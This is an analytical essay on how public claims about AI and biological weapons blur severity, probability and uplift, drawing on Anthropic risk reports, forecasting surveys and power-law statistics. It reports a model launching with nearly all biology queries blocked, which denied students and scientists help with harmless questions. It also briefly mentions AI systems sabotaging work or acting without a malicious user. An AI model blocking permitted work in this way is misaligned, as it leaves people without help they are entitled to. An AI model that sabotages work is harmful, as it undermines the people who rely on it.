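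The meaning of "existential" can shift in the same way. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a September 2026 New York Times story about scientists who may have used Claude for weapons research, called biological misuse an "existential risk of AI". A month earlier, Anthropic had judged it implausible that a pathogen alone could cause human extinction, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's August report.

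### A category with a minimum but no maximum

SB 53 sets no upper limit on the harm it calls catastrophic, so a weapon that might seriously injure 51 people and one that might kill 7 million can both create a "catastrophic risk". A model may pose such a risk only because it could help with an attack near the minimum. But the law also covers pandemics that someone starts with a model's expert help, so it is easy to conclude wrongly that any model posing a "catastrophic risk" could help start a pandemic.

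The top score in the UK's risk register also covers harms of very different sizes, including both pandemics and the larger chemical and biological attacks. Reporting only that the two "score the same" would be accurate but would mislead almost everyone. Officials could fix this by adding bands. Legislators have less room to do so because a legal duty either applies or doesn't, but people who cite the law can still say how large a harm they mean.

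### Weapons that spread and weapons that don't

The phrase "biological weapon" covers both anthrax and smallpox, and writers often add chemical weapons to it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* notes that several AI companies restricted their models because they could not rule out the models helping novices develop "chemical or biological weapons". This is accurate, since the companies do group the two, but it would also be true of a model that could help only with chemical weapons, which can't start an epidemic.

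In its February story, Axios followed a finding about chemical weapons with Amodei's figure of millions, which was about biology. Anthropic had seen the behaviour only in certain tests where Claude operated a computer, and had published it in an assessment that mainly covered what models might do without a malicious user. The short article therefore combined three dangers of very different sizes: chemical weapons, biological weapons and models acting without a malicious user.

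Even the word "virus" can mislead. BlueDot's essay on catastrophic pandemics cites work in which AI generated 16 new viruses, several of them more infectious than the natural viruses used as templates. All 16 infect bacteria, not people. The work shows that AI can design a working virus, but in an essay about pandemics, most readers will take "more infectious" to mean more infectious to humans.

### "Could" and "potential"

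When biologists say that a germ has "pandemic potential", they mean that it might spread widely if it got loose. They aren't estimating how likely anyone is to make or release it. The word "could" doesn't indicate probability either, since it applies to an event with a chance of one in ten as well as one in ten million.

The qualifier also tends to disappear as a story spreads. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) quoted the company's statement that scientists had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that they had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which presents a possible use of the research as what the scientists were doing.

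The stronger version may be right in some of the cases. Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication, told The New York Times that they were "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI. But a state weapons programme isn't necessarily working on a disease that spreads, so even Weber's reading doesn't establish a pandemic risk.

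### One step of an attack and the harm of a whole one

Claude Opus 4 improved people's scores for written plans by a factor of 2.53, which fell short of Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards. The forum post *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes this as improved performance on relevant tasks and says it was "enough to trigger" those safeguards. A reader who doesn't know that the scores were for written plans could easily apply the factor to successful attacks, and then to the death toll of a pandemic.

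A report from Harvard's Belfer Center opens with the collapse of supply chains and health systems in March 2020. It then describes a hypothetical plague, famine or biological attack that one person creates "with minimal training, only determination and technology". The thought experiment is legitimate, but it combines the scale of a natural pandemic with an attacker drawn from worries about AI. Readers need separate evidence that such a person could cause harm on that scale.

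Brent and McKelvey's RAND paper offers some evidence of this kind, though part of it concerns explosives. Their example of the self-taught Norwegian bomb-maker weakens the view that laboratory work always requires hands-on teaching. But it doesn't show how far a virus would spread, and explosives chemistry and virology share only some difficulties.

The definition of uplift can blur the line between a step and its consequences. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) defines it as "the AI capability boost, or how much more harm was caused with AI", but these are separate quantities. If a model halves the time someone spends reading papers for an attack that never happens, the capability boost is large and the added harm is zero.

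### The reasoning in Anthropic's February 2026 report

Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, is a useful test case because it explains its reasoning on magnitude, likelihood and priority under separate headings. In the section on known weapons, Anthropic starts by saying that individuals and small groups sometimes try to kill many people, and that chemical or biological weapons might "dramatically" increase the casualties.

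Anthropic uses natural disease rather than terrorism to illustrate the magnitude of harm. It gives COVID-19's economic cost in the main text but the death toll only in a footnote quoting three economists, who put excess deaths at 7–13 million. The same quotation cites estimates that the 1918 influenza killed 2% of the world's population and the Black Death 30% of Europe's. In discussing likelihood, the company acknowledges that terrorists' chemical and biological attacks have so far been rare, "with limited casualties".

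For now, Anthropic gives priority to biological threats with pandemic potential, because their consequences could make the expected harm substantial even if attempts are rare. It considers chemical weapons less likely to cause comparable harm, because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to reach "catastrophic levels", which would give the authorities chances to notice. It treats the share of the damage attributable to AI as a separate question.

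Anthropic's analysis is more open than most public discussion of the subject. A careful reader can see that its severity estimate comes from natural pandemics, that past attacks don't support the estimate, and that it applies mainly to one class of agent. Anthropic was also selective about which weapons it analyzed. It had dropped nuclear and radiological weapons for the time being because it judged that obtaining materials was a bigger obstacle for attackers than obtaining knowledge.

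Anthropic's sentence calling an effective attack with a pathogen "clearly a catastrophic risk" is still too broad. Anthrax is a pathogen, and an effective anthrax attack might kill thousands of people but would not start a pandemic. The statement about priorities corrects this a page later, but anyone who quoted the sentence alone would be treating every pathogen as if it were as dangerous as plague and influenza.

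Right after mentioning the limited casualties of past attacks, Anthropic writes that AI could materially increase the likelihood of "such events", and cites Righetti's study. The study examines an engineered epidemic, which Righetti calls "one narrow" pathway, and he says that anthrax and misuse by states require separate analysis. He also identifies three technical barriers that currently make such attacks very unlikely. The study therefore supports a claim about epidemics, but Anthropic's sentence seems to be about chemical and biological attacks in general. That wording suggests a smaller harm than the one studied, which is the opposite of the usual mistake.

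Anthropic doesn't give a death toll, the likelihood of an attack, or how much AI changes that likelihood. It argues that even a "relatively modest (but nontrivial)" increase in the risk should be a high priority. In an appendix, it says it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damages and sometimes reasons informally, but the section on weapons contains no such estimate.

By contrast, Anthropic works through an illustrative figure for sabotage by AI systems. In its example, if sabotage made a later global catastrophe 50% more likely, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe. This also assigns some of the catastrophe's severity to an act that might hurt nobody directly, but readers can see how much is assigned and what would change the result. Half is also well below "nearly as big", which is how Anthropic describes the impact in the main text.

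Under another rule in the appendix, Anthropic gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. By Anthropic's own account, terrorist attacks with these weapons have been both rare and less damaging, so their high priority depends entirely on the exception. The specific reason Anthropic gives is that AI could raise novices to the level of experts, a claim it was still trying to establish.

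### What changed in August

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in the August 2026 report that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. The arithmetic is sound. In February, Anthropic had cited an International Monetary Fund projection of $28 trillion in lost output, and 1% of that is $280 billion. This explains why a 1% chance would matter, but it isn't evidence that AI has created one.

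For novel weapons, Anthropic went further and estimated each step. It expects the damage to be at least ten times COVID-19's. As Mowshowitz reports them, the probabilities are:

- a 1–10% chance that a given well-resourced group or state attempts such a weapon
- a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds
- a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident

Multiplying the lowest figures gives a chance of 1 in 200,000 for each group, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500. Mowshowitz puts the overall range at 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which fits if Anthropic assumed about ten such groups. In February the company had said only that the whole sequence was "highly unlikely".

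Mowshowitz thinks even the top of the range is too low, because states have built such weapons before and dangerous germs have escaped by accident. He also warns against treating the high end of an estimate as the worst case when the whole model is uncertain. He may be right, but he can make these objections only because Anthropic published the steps behind its estimate. The top of the range is also 400 times the bottom, so if someone quotes only one end, their choice of end determines how alarming the estimate sounds.

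The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic also retrospectively changed its February rating to low because of the gap in its filters. About 50,000 people working for outside vendors had used the unfiltered models. Anthropic searched the conversations for harmful biological content and flagged 1,197. All but 62 came from its own teams or deliberate safety testing, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

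### The premise that has to hold

Written out in full, the argument that takes an AI test result to a pandemic looks like this:

1. A model significantly helps people without expert training to do some of the work of making a biological weapon.
2. The help applies to agents that could cause a pandemic.
3. Someone who wants to use such an agent would be more likely to succeed with this help than without it.
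4. A successful attack with such an agent could kill millions of people.
5. Therefore, the model increases the probability of an event that kills millions.

History supports premise 4, at least for some agents. Most of the research and argument is about premises 1 and 3. If the help is small, or few people want to carry out such an attack, the probability of an attack rises only slightly, but the possible death toll stays the same.

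Premise 2 connects the test result to the death toll. Without it, even if premises 1 and 4 are true, the model might only make events like the Oregon poisonings or the anthrax letters more common. People most often leave out this premise because the phrase "biological weapon" appears in the claims about both the test result and the death toll, which makes the premise seem unnecessary.

The evidence for premise 2 is mixed. In February, Anthropic used five kinds of test to assess help with known weapons, and two were specifically about virology. Brent and McKelvey tested guidance on recovering a live virus. Many laboratory skills carry over from one virus to another, so these tests give the premise some support. But the novices in the Active Site trial gained no significant advantage from AI. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the participants in its planning trial were planning to acquire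 a germ that spreads.

Working with a virus is also different from working with one that could cause a pandemic. The first of Righetti's three barriers is finding a suitable virus. He suggests that future AI systems might lower this barrier by making new discoveries or by spreading existing sensitive information. A test that tells people which virus to make skips this barrier, so a good result shows only that they can make a virus someone else has chosen.

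Official wording also leaves the size of the possible attack unclear. MCNAIR notes that Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. That wording could describe a model that helps only with chemical weapons, though this is unlikely because most of the published tests concern biology. Even for biological weapons, it doesn't distinguish anthrax from smallpox, which spreads far more easily between people.

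Developers could support premise 2 without publishing anything dangerous. For each test, they could say whether the biological agent spreads between people and whether an outbreak could spread too fast for ordinary containment measures.

### Is the argument an equivocation?

Critics of AI warnings could accuse developers and campaigners of equivocating, which means using a word in two senses and arguing as if it had only one. They could say that when sceptics press for evidence, developers and campaigners defend a modest claim, such as that a model improves written plans, but rely on a much larger claim about pandemics when they ask for laws or attention. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel called this tactic "motte and bailey", after a kind of medieval castle whose occupants lived in an exposed courtyard and retreated to the tower when attacked.

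An argument about biological weapons has to work with the same agent throughout, so one way to test it is to replace "biological weapon" with the name of an agent. If the agent is anthrax, the modest claim may well hold, but the conclusion about millions of deaths fails. The conclusion is reasonable for smallpox, but the modest claim then needs evidence about smallpox or a similar agent.

Anthropic's February report mostly avoids this problem, because the company names pandemic agents as its priority and treats chemical weapons separately. But its use of "catastrophic" is inconsistent. Anthropic repeats its policy's general definition, with existential threats as an example, yet writes in the section on weapons that a series of smaller chemical attacks could reach "catastrophic levels". No plausible series of sarin attacks threatens humanity's existence, so "catastrophic" must refer to something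 much smaller in that section.

The charge of equivocation fits public debate better than it fits any one speaker. Suppose a company writes that research "could support" weapons development, a newspaper drops the "could", and a campaigner cites the newspaper in an article about pandemics. None of them has made both the modest claim and the large one, so none has equivocated, but the campaigner's readers come to believe that someone has shown a pandemic risk. Accusing the company of bad faith would be unfair and would not correct that belief.

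### Two replies

Defenders of the larger claim can point out that some known agents, such as smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus, spread from person to person. Most people alive today have never been vaccinated against smallpox, and scientists have reconstructed the 1918 virus. Moving from "known biological weapons" to "pandemic" is therefore reasonable if the help covers agents like these. But their existence shows only that premise 2 could be true. Establishing whether a particular model helps with them requires evidence about that model. The danger from these agents also depends on current defences, which include stockpiled smallpox vaccine and some existing immunity to influenza.

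Another reply is that policy must cover the worst plausible use, because a developer has to put safeguards in place before it knows which agent an attacker will try. Anthropic gives this as its reason for concentrating on biology when it first added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4. It decided what to test and protect against based on the potential consequences, before it had any results, which is sensible for a precaution.

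But precautions have drawbacks, so the worst case can't be the only consideration. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. That also stopped many students and scientists from getting help with harmless questions.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons, the more destructive threat, higher than the risk from known ones. Yet it aimed its strongest filters at known weapons and, for novel ones, relied on monitoring its models' capabilities. It explained that broader filters could hold back valuable research, and that it wasn't clear they would do society more good than harm. That judgment is defensible, but it depends on probabilities and the downsides of filtering as well as on severity.

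The second reply also justifies a rule rather than a factual claim. A company can reasonably block a question because the answer might help someone make a contagious agent, but blocking it doesn't show that the company's model could help start a pandemic. Similarly, a ban on smoking at a petrol station doesn't show that any particular cigarette would have caused a fire.

### The reverse error

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by arguing that AI-assisted biological attacks will kill few people because past attacks killed few. The best-known past attacks used agents that spread poorly or not at all, so they are very weak evidence of how many people a contagious agent would kill. They do provide some evidence of how often people try and how often they fail, which bears on premise 3. Risk analysts sometimes call this mistake the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet's remark that people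 take the largest thing they have seen to be the largest there is.

Natural outbreaks show how badly this reasoning can fail. In 2019, someone could have pointed out that SARS, the most alarming new coronavirus of the century so far, had killed fewer than 800 people. COVID-19, caused by a related virus, went on to kill almost nine thousand times as many by the lower count. Human error may also have caused the 1977 influenza outbreak, which many researchers blame on a laboratory or a vaccine trial and which killed about 700,000 people by common estimates.

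Sceptics have better arguments. They can dispute premise 2 by showing that models give little help with contagious agents, or premise 3 by showing that people who get the help still fail. The Active Site trial is evidence against premise 3, though it was small and the models it used are now more than a year old.

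## How much of the expected harm comes from the largest attacks?

Even if a developer could show that its model helps people make contagious agents, an attack that killed millions might be so unlikely that smaller attacks accounted for most of the expected deaths. That depends on how quickly attacks become rarer as they become deadlier.

### Comparing a likely small attack with an unlikely pandemic

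Expected deaths are the number of deaths in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability, added up across all outcomes. A one-in-ten chance of an attack that kills 100 people adds 10 expected deaths, while a one-in-100,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million adds 100. The pandemic is 10,000 times less likely than the attack but 100,000 times deadlier, so it adds ten times as many expected deaths.

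The comparison is only as reliable as the estimate of the smaller probability. If the chance of the pandemic is really one in 10 million, it contributes one expected death, and the small attack contributes ten times as many. Hardly anyone can tell those two probabilities apart by intuition, and no historical record is long enough to distinguish them.

### How a power law works

Attacks come in many sizes. Statisticians often describe them with a power law, in which the chance that an attack kills more than *x* people is proportional to *x* to the power of minus *a*. The exponent *a* sets how fast the chance falls as *x* grows. If *a* is 1, attacks that are ten times deadlier are ten times rarer. If *a* is 2, they are a hundred times rarer, and if *a* is 0.5, they are about three times rarer.

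Power laws allow for much larger extremes than the bell curve that describes people's heights. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) point out in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* that if American heights followed a power law with roughly the same average, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

Suppose that every attack kills at least 50 people and that none can kill more than 100 million. The share of expected deaths that comes from attacks with more than 1 million deaths is then:

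(100,000,000^(1−*a*) − 1,000,000^(1−*a*)) ÷ (100,000,000^(1−*a*) − 50^(1−*a*))

If *a* is 0.7, the three terms are 251.2, 63.1 and 3.2, so attacks that kill more than a million people account for (251.2 − 63.1) ÷ (251.2 − 3.2), or about 76%, of expected deaths. If *a* is 1.4, the terms are 0.0006, 0.0040 and 0.2091, and the share is about 2%. About one attack in 1,000 kills more than a million people in the first case, compared with one in a million in the second. The average attack kills about 8,900 people in the first case and 175 in the second, although the smallest and largest possible attacks are the same in both.

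The assumed maximum also matters when *a* is below 1. With *a* at 0.7, lowering the maximum to 10 million deaths cuts the share from 76% to 51%, and raising it to a billion increases the share to 88%. With no maximum, the average would be infinite. With *a* at 1.4, the maximum makes almost no difference. The case for giving pandemics most of the weight therefore depends mainly on *a*, and there have been too few chemical and biological attacks to determine its value.

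### What past attacks suggest

Researchers have plenty of data on terrorism in general. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch used a database of attacks worldwide since 1968 and estimated the equivalent of *a* = 1.38 for deaths. (They report 2.38 because their exponent describes the chance of exactly *x* deaths instead of more than *x*, which adds one.) In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) estimated 1.4 from 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. With these values, attacks that kill more than a million people would account for only about 2% of expected deaths.

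But the data don't determine the shape of the curve. In 2007 Clauset and his co-authors rejected one common alternative to the power law, the log-normal distribution. By 2013 Clauset and Woodard had found that the log-normal and a third curve fitted the deadlier attacks about as well as the power law. Using all three, they estimated the chance of at least one attack as deadly as September 11 in New York (2,749 deaths) happening somewhere over those 40 years at between 11% and 35%. The curves move further apart at higher tolls, and nobody can check them at a million deaths, which is more than 360 times the toll of the deadliest attack in the data.

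The estimate also depends on which attacks researchers include. When Clauset and Woodard let their method choose where the power law begins, some versions started at four or five deaths instead of about ten, and *a* fell to about 1.2. For international attacks alone, it was 0.93. They also note that attacks with unconventional weapons have a heavier tail than those with guns, knives and explosives, so a larger share of them are very deadly. But chemical and biological attacks have been rare at every size.

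Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, take an exponent of 0.5 for chemical and biological terrorism from earlier research and extrapolate from it to estimate that about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. They call this model "naive", and it also mixes casualties with deaths. Their example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties, Aum Shinrikyo's, reaches that figure only if the injured are counted, yet they use the same exponent to estimate deaths. Since these attacks have injured far more people than they killed, a curve for casualties provides little evidence about the chance of billions of deaths.

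The table applies each value to the same range, from 50 to 100 million deaths.

| Value of *a* | Basis | Share of expected deaths from attacks that kill over 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | All terrorist attacks, Clauset and Woodard | 2% |
| 1.2 | The same attacks, with the curve starting at four or five deaths | 8% |
| 0.93 | International attacks only | 43% |
| 0.7 | Illustration | 76% |
| 0.5 | Chemical and biological terrorism, Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 90% |

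None of these percentages is a good estimate for AI-assisted attacks. No bombing could kill a million people, even if the curve fits smaller bombings well. The table is useful mainly for showing how much the percentage can change with a defensible choice of data.

### What past epidemics suggest

Epidemics seem a better guide to contagious weapons. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb examined major epidemics from the past 2,500 years and concluded that deaths have such a heavy tail that the average is infinite (*a* is below 1 in the notation used here). Álvaro Corral reanalysed the data in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020). He agreed that they are compatible with a power law but found that curves with lighter tails could explain them equally well.

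In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb argues that when *a* is below 1, people shouldn't base decisions about risk on an expected average, such as expected deaths, because nearly all the information is in the extreme events. The true average must be finite because deaths can't exceed the world's population, but an average that depends mostly on where someone places the maximum isn't much use for setting policy.

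Righetti estimated how many people an engineered epidemic would kill. Most of the sources he compared implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. When he excluded epidemics that killed more than 100 million people, the range fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. More than half of the average therefore seems to come from epidemics deadlier than any in the past century.

One curve may not fit all attacks, because contagious and non-contagious agents kill in different ways. Suppose that ordinary attacks kill 175 people on average and that a few attacks start an epidemic that kills 2.5 million, which is Righetti's central estimate. Epidemics then account for 93% of expected deaths if one attack in 1,000 starts one, half if about one in 14,000 does, and about 12.5% if one in 100,000 does. That proportion depends on which agents attackers can obtain and whether the disease spreads,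 and we can't estimate it from data on bombings.

If AI made every kind of attack twice as common, expected deaths would double, but the largest attacks would still account for the same share of them. If AI mainly helped people make contagious agents, both the total and that share would rise. If a developer reports only how much its model improves attackers' chances of success, readers can't tell which of these changes to expect.

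### From a capability test to expected deaths

Righetti's model has six parameters:

- how many people there are at each level of scientific training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- what share could also get past practical obstacles, such as checks on DNA orders and the police
- how many of those people would try in a given year
- how likely a released virus is to kill at least 10,000 people
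- how many people such an epidemic would kill

He estimates that about 89,000 people could engineer a virus today, and that 981,000 could if AI helped with laboratory work and planning. In that scenario, he puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1.0% and expected deaths at 14,000 a year, up from 2,000. If AI could also identify a new virus comparable to the one that caused COVID-19, expected deaths would be 52,000 a year.

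These death figures are probably too low as averages. Multiplying 1.0% by 2.5 million gives about 25,000 deaths a year, but Righetti gives 14,000. His figure appears to be the median of his simulations, which gives no extra weight to the few with enormous death tolls, while an expected value should include them in full. His range for the scenario is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year.

Righetti also concludes, correctly, that the scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The definition depends on the size of a harm, not on expected deaths, so an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would meet it whether its yearly chance was 1% or one in a billion.

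*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) proposes a score for AI models that is meant to resemble expected casualties per incident. It divides an attack into research, procurement, building and deployment, and includes a table of average casualties from events involving each agent since 1975. Historical averages are risky inputs for such a score because, if rare events cause most of the deaths, a few decades of data will usually contain none of them and the average will be too low.

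### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) covers a single level of severity, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, to estimate the chance of such an epidemic in 2028. Participants then revised their estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI gained a particular capability.

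In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. In the influenza scenario, it fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

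The chance of passing a single threshold doesn't show how much of the harm comes from the largest epidemics. A 0.3% annual chance of more than 100,000 deaths implies at least 300 expected deaths a year, but 7,500 if such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average. Two forecasters could therefore agree on 0.3% and still differ 25-fold on expected deaths. The 0.3% also isn't directly comparable with Righetti's baseline of 0.15%, which covers only individuals and very small groups and starts at 10,000 deaths.

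Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken at face value, the experts' answers imply that the risk for 2028 should now be about 1.5%. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, the median was still 0.3%. They ran the survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, alongside Active Site's laboratory trial. The participants were different, and the event was now defined as 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But they suggest that people overestimate how much a single test result will change their minds.

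Three months later, Parry and colleagues told forecasters that AI had given novices no significant advantage in the trial. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median fell only slightly, to 0.2%, perhaps because the definition includes laboratory accidents and attacks by experts, which don't depend on what novices can do.

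Surveys that ask about two levels of severity are more informative. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050. The experts also gave a 1% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by then if AI progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so even the 1% implies at least 8 million expected deaths. The smaller kind of event would have to kill about 13 million people on average to match that. If these forecasts are right, the larger catastrophes probably account for most of the expected deaths, although their main causes may not be biological. Forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks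 and failures in critical infrastructure.

Which group of forecasters is more worried can also depend on the death toll they are asked about. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of a 2022 forecasting tournament, biological risk experts expected more attacks with at least 1,000 deaths than superforecasters did, but fewer with at least 100,000. Yet the experts put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' figure.

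Asking experts about several levels of severity can fail to help if each level covers a wide range or combines deaths with other kinds of harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to divide their probabilities among five severity levels for each of 24 AI risks. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average probability of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years was 21.5%. An outcome could qualify through more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or severe damage to things such as democracy, so 21.5% is not the probability of a million deaths. The level below covers about a hundred to a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

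### A tolerable probability for each death toll

Regulators of nuclear plants, chemical works and similar hazards assess severity and probability together using a frequency-fatality curve, usually called an F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, and the vertical axis shows how often engineers expect an accident that kills at least that many. A regulator draws a limit on the same graph, and a plant whose curve rises above the limit must reduce the risk or close.

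Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested in 2001 that an accident at an industrial site that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance is above one in 5,000 a year. Dutch planners have used a stricter limit for deadlier accidents at hazardous sites, with one in 100,000 a year for ten deaths and one in 10 million a year for 100. Because they tolerate only a hundredth of the chance for ten times the deaths, they treat one accident that kills 100 people as worse than ten that each kill ten.

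Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung discuss similar limits for AI in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They define a risk threshold by the likelihood and severity of harm, which a company can state as a single pair of values or plot on a graph. Most AI developers rely on capability thresholds instead, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

"This model poses a catastrophic risk because it could help novices make biological weapons" is a typical vague claim. A developer could replace it with a table like this one, in which all the estimates are invented.

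| Deaths in one attack | Chance the model adds per year, without safeguards | Highest tolerable added chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |

The limits start from the British figure and fall proportionally as the number of deaths rises. This hypothetical model stays within the limits for 50 and 1,000 deaths but exceeds the limit for 100,000 deaths tenfold, even though an attack that large is the least likely of the three. The developer would therefore need to concentrate its safeguards on contagious agents. A critic could dispute the one-in-a-million estimate without arguing about the word "catastrophic". Taleb's objection to averages doesn't apply to the table, because each row gives the chance of exceeding a certain death toll, not a mean.

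### Would the probabilities be guesses?

Estimates of the chance of a large outbreak are unreliable for now. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of forecasters put that chance at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Specialists were unreliable even on a question with a known answer. The median virologist predicted that 40% of novices with AI would complete the core laboratory tasks, but 5.2% did.

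*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that developers rely on studies of uplift for weapons risks because they lack reliable estimates for rare, severe events. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the main gap in the evidence on biological and chemical weapons is in getting from demonstrated capabilities to risk estimates, and that it is unclear whether current tests overestimate or underestimate the risk. A company could also choose its assumptions so that its estimate stayed just under the limit.

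The reply is that a company can't avoid guessing, because releasing a model means judging the remaining risk acceptable, and that judgment involves a probability even if nobody writes it down. Writing it down at least lets outsiders test it. Righetti's readers, for example, can replace any of his six parameters and see how the result changes.

A rough estimate can also be good enough when it is far from the limit. Under the limits in the table, a model could add at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills at least 10,000 people. Righetti's scenario adds almost one percentage point, about 9,000 times as much. If he had overestimated the increase a hundredfold, it would still be 90 times the limit. Precision would matter much more for a model near the limit. People could also reasonably object to the limit itself, because the British figure applies to a single industrial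 site and a legislature might accept more risk from a technology that could also help scientists develop vaccines.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to release, at least until risk estimates improve. Parry and colleagues' survey shows how this could work. Forecasters said they would raise their estimate of the yearly chance of a large outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of novices with AI completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 5% of those without it. A company that considered such an increase intolerable could require stronger safeguards before novices using its models reached a 25% success rate in a similar trial.
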